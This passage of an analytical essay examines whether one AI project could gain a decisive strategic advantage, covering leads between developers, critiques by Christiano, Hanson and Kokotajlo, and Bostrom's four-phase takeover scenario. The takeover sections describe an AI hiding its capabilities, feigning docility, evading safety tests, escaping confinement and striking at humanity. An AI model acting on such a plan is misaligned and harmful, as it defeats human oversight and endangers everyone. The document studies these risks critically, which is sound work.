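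Bostrom expects better surveillance and global trade to shorten leads but not eliminate them. Some projects will have better staff or better luck, and a rival that has chosen the wrong method may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading-group guide to this chapter, one reader asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Others answered that the code might suit only the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own method was losing. Those delays would last weeks or months, so stealing the code would still remove most of a long lead.

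### What a head start turns into

Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before its rival, it reaches strong superintelligence when the rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to make its position permanent by disabling the competition.

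If the lead is L months, the rival reaches the crossover at month L + 9, and the leader finishes at month 12. The leader therefore finishes before the rival's crossover if L is more than three, which is the length of the final stretch. The nine slow months before that stretch do not affect this threshold. With a lead of only one month, the rival would be two months past the crossover when the leader finished, and would finish one month later. A takeoff that lasted several years could still produce a single winner if its last phase took a few weeks.

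Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill. The gap between them is small while both are climbing, and it widens when the leader reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

How much more capable the leader becomes depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose the follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, L months later. If capability rises by a fixed amount each month, the ratio between the two shrinks towards 1. If it grows exponentially and doubles every d months, the ratio stays fixed:

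Leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

If two projects each double their capability every three months and one is six months behind, the leader stays two doublings ahead, or four times as capable, throughout the takeoff, so exponential growth alone never turns a modest lead into an overwhelming one.

The ratio does grow if each doubling takes less time than the one before, as happens when a system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence. Capability is then proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present month and T is the month in which the formula gives infinity. The follower's capability is proportional to 1/(T − t + L), so the ratio is:

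(T − t + L) / (T − t)

For T = 24 months and a lag of six months, this gives:

| Month | Months left before T | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 6 | 2 |
| 22 | 2 | 4 |
| 23.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 23.9 | 0.1 | 61 |

The two projects would have looked like close competitors during the first year and a half, because nearly all of the gap opens in the last few weeks. Bostrom's own 18-month model of an intelligence explosion shows the same pattern. When the leader reaches a thousand times its capacity at the crossover, a rival six months behind has reached just under four times.

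The large ratios also appear just before the formula gives infinity, where it is least believable. If the leader's growth eventually levels off and the follower stays on the same path, the follower reaches the same level L months after the leader, and the advantage disappears. In this model, a six-month lead gives at most a few months of dominance, unless the leader uses that time to stop the follower.

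### Copying, secrecy and size

In practice, followers copy the leader, which is easier than inventing, so the leader faces what Bostrom calls a headwind. A government may also tax a successful company, break it up or seize it. But Bostrom thinks a follower that drops too far behind can lose the benefit of copying, as a racing cyclist loses the shelter of the riders in front. The leader may have moved to methods that do not work on the follower's older equipment, or the follower may no longer understand what the leader is doing. A leader that far ahead might also be able to stop leaks or sabotage other projects.

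Bostrom expects an AI system to be better than a human organisation at keeping a lead. Companies become less efficient as they grow, because employees have their own interests and some sell secrets or leave for a competitor. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so the system could grow very large and still keep a secret. This advantage begins only when the AI does most of the work, because while people run the project it will leak secrets as companies do. The advantage also depends on the builders getting thousands of parts or copies to share one set of aims, which may be difficult.

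Grace points out that a very capable AI may not be a single actor. A company could sell copies of its system to thousands of customers, and the copies together could be worth more than all human labour. Nobody would have a decisive advantage, because the copies would work for different owners. Powerful technologies usually spread this way. Grace doubts that a successful project would struggle to decide whether to sell its technology or hoard it, since one choice will probably be obviously better at the time. For example, the inventor of writing would have gained little by keeping it secret to seize power.

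Bostrom also distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators, but the United States government decided what to do with the bomb. In 2014 he did not rule out a lone programmer building the first superintelligence, if the last step was one simple idea added to decades of published research. That now looks far-fetched, given how much the leading systems cost. He also expected governments to nationalise any project they thought was close to a takeoff, in which case a small project would no longer be small.

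### One project against everyone else

Christiano objected, in a guest section of Grace's guide, that being far ahead of the second project is not enough if all the others together are stronger. New technologies normally spread through the whole world or, in wartime, at least through one country or alliance. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world, and thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

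A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output at the time. Christiano acknowledged in the discussion that this would still be a modest share. A 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

Budgets have grown enormously since then. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, and the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta add up to about $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. The same calculation gives:

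| Annual budget | Gain needed to equal an eighth of world output | Gain needed to equal all of it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's team, 2014) | 10,000-fold | 80,000-fold |
| $20 billion (an imaginary laboratory, 2026) | 750-fold | 6,000-fold |
| $205 billion (Alphabet, 2026) | 73-fold | 585-fold |
| $740 billion (the four companies together, 2026) | 20-fold | 162-fold |

These figures make the companies look stronger than they are. Much of the money buys computers that serve customers, so a company that spends $205 billion spends less than that on research. A company also has to gain relative to everyone else. If a better model makes all companies ten times as productive, Alphabet is no nearer to dominating them.

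Even so, the objection is much weaker than it was. If capability grows exponentially and doubles every three months, a 10,000-fold advantage requires a lead of 40 months, and a 73-fold advantage about 19. If the growth formula instead reaches infinity on a finite date, a leader six months ahead is 73 times as capable as the follower about two and a half days before that date, and 10,000 times as capable only in the last half hour. A large company with an ordinary lead would therefore still need extremely steep growth to overpower the world by productivity alone.

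A leading project might not have to rely on productivity alone. One reader of the guide replied to Christiano that a project needs only a well-chosen part of the world's resources, such as the world's armies, and could steal what it did not earn. Christiano thought the greater danger was that governments would confiscate the assets of a company that became too powerful. But he allowed that what counts as valuable could change suddenly. If the ability to do AI research went quickly from being a small part of the economy to the most important part, a company's share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01% to 90%.

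Other readers discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men with better weapons defeated states of millions. European diseases and large numbers of local people who hated their rulers also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI could find human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions. The conquests suggest that economic output is a poor measure of a technological lead, since neither Cortés nor Pizarro commanded a bigger economy than the one he conquered. They do not show how large the lead has to be.

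Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, sets Hanson's objection against the fifth chapter. Hanson argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many separate skills or modules, and so "there's no one place to improve it". A system much better than the world at innovation would need better versions of thousands of modules, far more than one project could produce. Better software helps people write better software both inside and outside the project, so this feedback doesn't give the project an advantage. A project that cuts itself off to protect its discoveries also gives up the income from selling them. Hanson suggests that a person in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming might have imagined a single blacksmith forging it and ruling the world with it.

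Hanson supports his view partly with research on innovation in general. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks progress consists mostly of many small improvements with an occasional larger one, and that citations to academic papers show the same pattern in every field. He also estimated there that human-level AI was at least a century away, which the progress of the past few years makes very hard to believe.

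Language models have also weakened the picture of AI as thousands of separate modules. Developers train one large network on a broad range of text and tasks. A bigger or better-trained network improves at translation, programming and mathematics together, so developers can largely improve these abilities in one place. But Hanson was right that discoveries spread. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google did not gain a decisive advantage from this major advance, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

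### Could a gradual takeoff still have one winner?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project could dominate without an intelligence explosion. He accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at more than 30%.

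Kokotajlo compares armies using the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. He asks readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 appearing in the world of 1910. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. He concludes that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. If progress runs 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it runs 100 times faster, about four months.

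A project could build up such a lead by using everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would then always have more to work with than any single competitor, without having to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected spies and leaks to become only slightly more effective, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still didn't build a bomb until four years after the United States. Money need not be an obstacle either, since the AI company DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time and its parent company covered the losses.

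In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leading companies stop publishing, and the foremost project's one-year lead shrinks to six months halfway through the takeoff. He equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. His multipliers actually give 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then. The comparison with Germany also overstates the company's advantage, because a country 30 years ahead has its own factories, fuel, trained soldiers and weapons, while a company 30 years ahead in AI buys most of what it needs from the rest of the world, which is not 30 years ahead.

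Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which none of the essay's critics had noticed as far as he could tell. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year and one project has kept 300 to itself, which puts it three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the others need only about four months to make 300 discoveries, so the project's lead in time shrinks by nine-tenths even though nothing has leaked.

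The required lead also shrinks, from 30 years to three, so making everyone faster does not bring the leader any closer to domination. Thirty years at the old pace and three years at the new pace both produce 3,000 discoveries. The project's lead is 300 discoveries both before and after the acceleration, a tenth of what it needs.

The leader does better if its acceleration comes from its own discoveries. Kokotajlo imagines two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This corresponds to every project keeping all its discoveries secret, and it matches the fixed ratio of exponential growth. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind supplied most of the push for both cars. The distance between them then grows only a little, and the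 gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo concluded that his argument was wrong, but he still thought a company could gain a decisive advantage. He thought it would probably do so if about 30% of the strategically relevant research took place inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also pointed out that a company need not fight a government if it can gain control of one through lobbying, activism and perhaps less respectable methods. He usually imagined that AI systems had already taken over the company. By then he had become more interested in points of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome even if nobody yet rules the world, than in decisive advantages.

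Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he rejected the idea that a private company would do it. Kokotajlo had also argued that the other projects would find it hard to unite against the leader, because AI research depended on a few exceptional people talking face to face. Christiano expected computers, energy and data to matter more. The spending figures for 2026 support Christiano's view. They also make a government a more plausible leader than it was in 2019, because a government can tax a whole economy to fund a secret project for as long as it earns nothing.

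### Openness and distillation

What developers choose to publish partly determines how much of a leader's progress comes from public research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers a world where developers promptly release their code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Projects then differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. This makes it less likely that one project will monopolise the benefits of AI or that a singleton will form.

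Bostrom does not think it is clearly good for openness to shrink the leader's margin. A leader with a comfortable margin can stop for six months to build and test safeguards, but it would lose its place if a dozen rivals were just behind. Openness can also help a small group as well as hold it back. A group ten times as large has more than ten times the chance of winning if every project has to discover everything for itself, but only about ten times the chance if all the knowledge is public and only one insight is missing. If there is also a hardware overhang, openness makes an obscure team more likely to win.

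Bostrom also noted that a developer could publish freely for years and stop when the race became serious. Something close to this has happened. In 2017 he described the leading developers as highly though not completely open, and said the new company OpenAI had built openness into its brand. The best models of 2026 are closed, and customers use them over the internet without seeing how they work.

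That lets a company sell its technology without giving it away, which weakens Hanson's point about lost income. But competitors can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

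Whichever account is right, distillation works only on a model that its owner lets other people use. A leader that withdrew its best system from sale would immediately stop others from distilling it, but would lose the revenue from that system. Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the leading companies stop releasing their best models, would therefore remove one of the main things that now keep competitors close to the leader. A follower that had relied on distillation could find that it was much further behind than its test scores had suggested.

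### The distance between developers in 2026

In public tests, several developers score close together and often change places. The company Artificial Analysis combines a range of tests of AI models into an Intelligence Index. On 9 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had drawn level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By late October, on a revised version of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model with 50.

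Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 was behind three newer models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, five points above its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Claude Fable 5.2 was first, with 65. Google had gained ten points in those three weeks.

A lead in index points can be roughly converted into time, though it doesn't measure power. OpenAI gained five points in the roughly ten weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, Anthropic's three-point lead equals about six weeks of progress. If capability doubles every three months, a six-week lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower, which is far from any of the ratios in Christiano's calculation.

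The order also depends on the test. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an index from Epoch AI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but they too found it poor at software engineering. A lead in a single field such as AI research may matter more than a lead on average, because skill at AI research feeds back into further AI progress in a way that skill at designing bridges mostly doesn't.

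The gap between the best closed model and the best open one is wider and even more sensitive to the choice of tests. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index and relied more on private questions, and the gap went from 3 points to 12 even though the models had not changed. If the private questions measure ability more accurately, part of the apparent catching up came from tests that had become too easy or too familiar.

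All of these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside the company can use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Even the public version, Claude Fable 5, was hard to measure. On about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, its safeguards passed requests to an older model, so the score partly reflected the older model's ability. A company hoarding its best work in the way Kokotajlo described would look from outside as if it had made no recent progress.

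There is also a little evidence about the unreleased models. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that no algorithm can solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's result, which the company released on 26 October. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. That was ten days before OpenAI published, so the model could not have learned the answer from OpenAI's publication.

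Two companies had systems capable of the same remarkable discovery in the same month, so it is unlikely that either was years ahead. A lead of several months is still plausible, since the stronger system might have been able to solve the problem for some time before anyone asked it to. If capability grows faster towards the end, a lead of several months would look like this until shortly before it became decisive.

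## Bostrom's four-phase takeover, step by step

Bostrom thinks that if one project pulls far enough ahead of the others, the resulting power would lie chiefly with the machine itself, which might be able to overpower its makers as well as everyone else. Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* tells a four-phase story of how this could happen. The story assumes that the machine has a motive to take over and that it has no equals yet. Takeoff speed matters to the story mainly because it affects the second assumption.

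### Six superpowers

Bostrom lists six tasks that matter in a struggle for power. A system that is good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". He uses specific tasks because a general score would not reveal whether an AI could take over the world. If someone showed that a machine had an IQ of 6,455, he remarks, nobody would know what it could do, since it might be brilliant at IQ tests and little else.

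| Superpower | What the system does well | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improves AI systems, including itself | Raises its other abilities |
| Strategizing | Plans and forecasts | Reaches distant goals against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understands and persuades people | Recruits helpers, sways governments, talks its way out of confinement |
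| Hacking | Finds and exploits flaws in computer systems | Takes over computers, money and machinery |
| Technology research | Designs advanced technologies | Creates weapons and means of surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Does valuable intellectual work | Earns money to buy equipment, services and influence |

Whether an AI has a superpower depends on how capable everyone else is. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, it must be substantially more capable than the rest of civilisation combined. For the other three superpowers, Bostrom compares it with the people it would have to beat, such as rival strategists or computer-security experts. He concludes that at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time. For example, if two AI systems each did as much research as all the world's human laboratories together, neither would have the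 technology research superpower.

No AI system in use in 2026 comes close to this standard. To have the intelligence amplification superpower, a single system would have to outdo all the world's AI researchers and the AI tools they use. Even at Anthropic, AI probably still accounts for less than half of the progress in AI research.

An AI with one superpower may be able to gain the others, most directly if it starts with intelligence amplification, because a system that is very good at improving AI can give itself whatever skills it lacks. Bostrom uses this to argue against the common picture of an AI as a clever nerd who doesn't understand people. An early self-improving system might fit that picture, because it mostly needs to be good at programming and mathematics, but it could develop social skills later.

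The remaining superpowers work less directly. A system skilled at strategy could get human researchers to choose it for improvement, and a very productive one could pay for the research. A system skilled at hacking could steal the computers it needed to grow. These methods take longer, and most require people to cooperate or at least not to notice. Bostrom leaves open whether a system could have some superpowers and lack the others for long.

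### Pre-criticality

In the first phase, scientists build what Bostrom calls a seed AI, a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first, it has no resources of its own. People pay for its computers, can switch it off and do most of the work of developing it. Over time, the seed AI does more of that work itself.

Many things could end the scenario in this phase, such as a failed research method or an investor who loses patience. The phase can last for decades, so it does not need a fast takeoff.

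### Recursive self-improvement

The second phase is the only one that consists of growth in intelligence. It begins at roughly the crossover, when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its human programmers, and in Bostrom's version an intelligence explosion follows. The AI gains the intelligence amplification superpower, uses it to acquire the other five superpowers, and is strongly superintelligent by the end of the phase.

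The AI's growth could stall in this phase if further improvements became too hard to find or the system ran short of computers. Its operators might also notice and halt it, or a rival might catch up. An explosion that lasted days would leave operators and rivals almost no time to act, so speed protects the AI. The later phases depend on one system ending up far beyond all the others, and a fast takeoff is only one way for that to happen.

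### Covert preparation

At the start of the third phase, the AI is far more intelligent than anyone else but has few means of acting. It still runs on its makers' computers, and they could switch it off if they became alarmed. It makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become, and pretends to be docile. If its makers have confined it, it also has to escape. Bostrom assumes the plan will have no flaw that people today can easily see, which rules out the plots of many films in which humanity wins.

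During this phase the AI gains computers, money and some way of affecting the physical world. It could take control of robots and automated laboratories, or pay or persuade people to act for it. Bostrom thinks one willing human helper would probably be enough. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, an AI makes a breakthrough in molecular design, has commercial laboratories produce its designs, and finds one person to do the remaining physical work. The first crude products then help make better ones. Bostrom points out that apart from the technical breakthroughs, the steps need no more than human intelligence, since people persuade strangers online to follow simple instructions every day.

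Bostrom also warns readers not to dwell on the details, because a superintelligence might find a better plan than any a human can invent. This is reasonable, but it makes the scenario hard to test. Showing that one plan would fail does not refute the scenario, because the argument then rests on the general claim that enough intelligence will find some way to power.

Discovery is the main danger to the AI in this phase. An employee might become suspicious, a bank might query a payment, or a safety test might reveal an ability the system was hiding. The preparation does not need a fast takeoff and could take years, but a fast second phase makes concealment easier. If a system becomes superintelligent over a weekend, its makers have no chance to measure the change, whereas a system that grows over several years has to mislead people who keep testing it.

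### Overt implementation

The last phase begins when the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. With its plan, resources and any weapons already prepared, it takes control of the world. Bostrom suggests it might begin with a "strike" that kills humanity and destroys any automatic systems that could resist, using a technology it had invented and spread in secret. It could also subvert politics, financial markets or existing weapons, but Bostrom thinks these methods may be unnecessarily slow because they work at the pace of human minds and institutions.

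The AI may not need to strike. If it were certain that nobody could interfere, it might cover the Earth with solar panels and computing centres within days or weeks, killing people by destroying their habitat.

Little could stop the AI by this point except one of its weapons failing on first use or a rival it had overlooked. This phase does not need a fast takeoff either. The strike and the construction are sudden, but the growth in intelligence is already over, so the AI could seize power in an afternoon even if it had taken decades to become superintelligent.

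### If the second phase takes ten years

If the AI doubles its capability once a year for ten years after the crossover, it ends up about a thousand times as capable as when it started. A ten-day explosion might produce the same gain, but the world would change far less in ten days than in ten years.

If capability doubles every year, a rival one year behind is always half as capable as the leader. A lead of five years, the longest in Bostrom's six technology races, would make the leader 32 times as capable as its nearest rival. The leader would need a ten-year lead to finish while its rival was only at the crossover. With an ordinary lead, the system would enter the third phase with rivals not far below it in capability, and would probably have none of the six superpowers.

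Engineers would test each year's version and customers would use it, so the AI could not easily hide how capable it was. Instead, it would have to hide its goals through ten years of retraining and inspection. Meanwhile, security experts could use their own AI systems to repair weak points.

But the AI would also need to steal less, because over ten years companies would give it access to their accounts and laboratories to make use of it, and some would let it run factories. In the second phase, it would acquire much of what Bostrom's AI has to obtain secretly in the third. The slow version therefore requires the AI to remain trusted for years, and either to gain an unusually long lead or to face rival systems that fail to stop it. If those conditions hold, the fourth phase can go exactly as in the original.

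### When the covert phase can be skipped

Secrecy is useful to the AI only while people can still stop it. If it is already too strong to stop at the end of the second phase, it can go straight to the fourth. Intelligence alone would not make it that strong, because people could stop a superintelligence on a single isolated computer by cutting the power. It would also need copies in many places and machines it could control. It is more likely to have these after a long period of slower progress, when much of the world's industry has already been automated.

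The AI can also skip the preparation if people have already trusted it with power. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes AI systems making up a growing share of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to develop more of them and give them more control. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and a company that involves people in every decision may lose to a cheaper and faster competitor. The AI doesn't have to escape or steal anything, because its owners have already connected it to what it needs. It may conceal harmful aims while it gains its position, or it may develop them only afterward.

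A gradual handover suits a slow takeoff, since institutions need time to come to rely on a system, but a fast takeoff could still follow. Sotala notes that an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful, and it would then begin the fast takeoff already in charge of part of the economy.

### From intelligence to power

The third and fourth phases assume that a much more intelligent system will be much more powerful. Bostrom supports this by arguing that humans dominate the Earth because their brains have a slightly larger set of faculties than those of other animals, which lets them accumulate knowledge and technology over generations.

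In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable power. Bostrom asks readers to imagine a gap between a superintelligence and humans like the one between humans and mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between elephants and mice, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. He also rejects the idea that a superintelligence could easily outwit the combined efforts of eight billion people.

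*Superintelligence 8*, the reading-group guide to the chapter, quotes Davis and adds a related doubt, that people may have become powerful more because they got better at storing and sharing information than because of their general intelligence. One reader pointed out that humanity's abilities have grown far more in the past 20,000 years than any change in intelligence could explain. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

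If a civilisation's power comes mainly from its culture, an AI starts in a strong position, because it can read most of what people have written and its copies can share what they learn. But that power also depends on factories and trained workers, which an AI cannot acquire by reading.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered Davis in 2015. Its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, points out that an AI need not be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage. Humans have one over chimpanzees, although human power has many limits. The reply also argues that the elephant is a poor guide, because the advantages Bostrom expects machines to have are much larger than the differences between animals' brains, and different in kind.

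Davis wrote that "all that running faster does is to save you time". MIRI responds by imagining a group of artificial scientists who are no better than human ones but think a million times faster. They would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. A person who went back a thousand years with modern knowledge and equipment might well become extremely powerful, and these scientists would gain a much longer head start.

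MIRI concedes that they might have to wait for equipment. If a discovery depends on a huge particle accelerator, building it may take longer than all the thinking. The concession is larger than it looks. If W is the time a project spends on thinking, B is the time it spends on building and testing, and thinking becomes s times faster, then:

Total time = W/s + B

A ten-year project might consist of six years of thinking and four years of building and testing. If thinking becomes a million times faster, the six years shrink to about three minutes, but building and testing still take four years, so the whole project goes 2.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only three more minutes. To finish much sooner, the AI has to get by with fewer tests or build faster.

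Bostrom has another answer to Davis, which relies less on extraordinary intelligence. He thinks present-day humanity is already capable enough to colonise much of the reachable universe eventually, if it was patient, careful about existential risks and free of intelligent opponents. People with stone axes and fire may have been capable enough too. Without opponents, a system can take as long as it likes to acquire whatever it lacks.

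This makes the elephant less of a problem. But if modest abilities are enough when nobody resists, the argument depends heavily on the absence of opponents, and so on how far ahead the first project is.

### Practical obstacles

Other critics accept that the AI is very intelligent but object that takeover stories skip the work needed to get from intelligence to a takeover. New weapons require materials, precise manufacturing and repeated tests. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from first designs to large-scale production, and the American aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI could not replace every experiment with a simulation, because it would lack the data to make the simulation accurate. The number of scientists has also grown enormously since the mid-twentieth century without an obvious acceleration in progress, which suggests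 that research is often limited by something other than the amount of thinking.

Defenders of the scenario reply that intelligence can partly replace trial and error. An expert at a video game can finish it far faster than a good player because the expert wastes no moves. An AI that understood chemistry or engineering that well might need only a small fraction of the usual experiments. It could also choose among many possible technologies, and would need only one where thought could replace most of the testing.

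The fighter and the carrier are not very close to what Bostrom describes, since each needed thousands of suppliers and had to satisfy a government. But nobody has shown that a decisive weapon could be made with as little building and testing as his scenario requires. These obstacles mostly affect the third phase, covert preparation. If preparation takes five years instead of five days, a takeover is still possible, but the AI has to keep a large project secret all that time. An AI that openly runs factories for its owners would have much less to hide, so the objection is weakest against the scenario in which people hand over control gradually.

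Money is useful only as long as other people honour it, and authorities can freeze the accounts of an owner who frightens them. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, readers imagined an AI that traded shares so well it began acquiring much of the world's wealth. One replied that governments would close the stock markets before letting a single trader win everything.

The critics also doubt that an AI could command people. Napoleon and Genghis Khan inspired loyalty through their presence and their victories, and a system that communicates by text has neither. It could work through a human leader, but would then depend on that person. Defenders answer that advisers have often held the real power behind a ruler, and that an AI trained on human writing and millions of conversations would have had plenty of practice dealing with people.

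### How persuasive AI systems are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested part of this last claim in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader, in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. The AI systems moved them about 14 points further than a neutral conversation did. Debaters who had competed at world championships were six points less effective than the AI systems, even though they could choose their issues, prepare in advance and win cash bonuses.

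The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, they were still four points behind. None of the 275 people tested in these first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI systems were on average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

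The advantage seems to have come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. These results count against Davis's remark about running faster, though they do not suggest a deeper understanding of human psychology. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, in which the faster writer can make three times as many points.

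The AI systems are still a long way from Bostrom's social manipulation superpower. Changing a stranger's answer on a survey is much easier than getting an official to break the law or a general to disobey orders. The participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and they had at most £1 to lose. Humans might also be more persuasive face to face, or with people who already trust them. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

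Bostrom's third phase also requires the AI to influence people without alarming them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, it argued against some users' opinions of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from chance. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved it 21 points.

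The hidden persuader had few chances to bring up the policy, and after five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, and the share rose to 60%. On the researchers' broader measure of opinion, the hidden campaign had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. If all of that effect came from the 60% who heard the argument, the effect on them was still only about a sixth of the open conversation's, so a lack of openings explains only part of the difference.

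This is a bigger problem for an AI that has to hide what it is arguing for than for one that only has to hide its motive. A system could openly recommend that a company connect it to more computers and give honest reasons, without revealing its own purpose. It might also need to convince only a handful of people in the right jobs, which is a different task from shifting the average opinion of thousands.

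## A superintelligence that is contained first and gets out later

In Bostrom's four-phase takeover scenario, a confined AI must escape during its covert preparation phase. Bostrom covers this step only briefly, but it could take years. People remain in control as long as operators keep the superintelligence contained, so a takeover could come long after superintelligence is first built. The length of the takeoff does not determine the length of this delay.

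### Two timelines

Suppose an AI takes ten years to rise from human level to superintelligence. Its operators contain it for three years, then it gets out and takes over the world within a week. A second AI makes the same rise in two days and stays contained for five years before it takes over, also within a week.

| | Slow rise | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Human level to superintelligence | 10 years | 2 days |
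| Time in containment | 3 years | 5 years |
| Takeover | 1 week | 1 week |
| Human level to loss of control | About 13 years | About 5 years |

Anyone who saw only the last week of the slow case might call it a hard takeoff, although the machine did not become more intelligent that week. In the hard takeoff, people have two more years with a superintelligence that they can still switch off. Bostrom's warning that a fast takeoff leaves almost no time to respond applies only if the system can act on the world as soon as it is superintelligent.

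Speed still affects whether the containment works. In the two-day case, the operators must have built it in advance for a machine far more capable than any they had seen. In the ten-year case, they can test each restriction on a series of weaker systems and fix whatever fails. But over ten years they may also get used to giving the system access, and may no longer be trying to contain it by the end.

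### The treacherous turn

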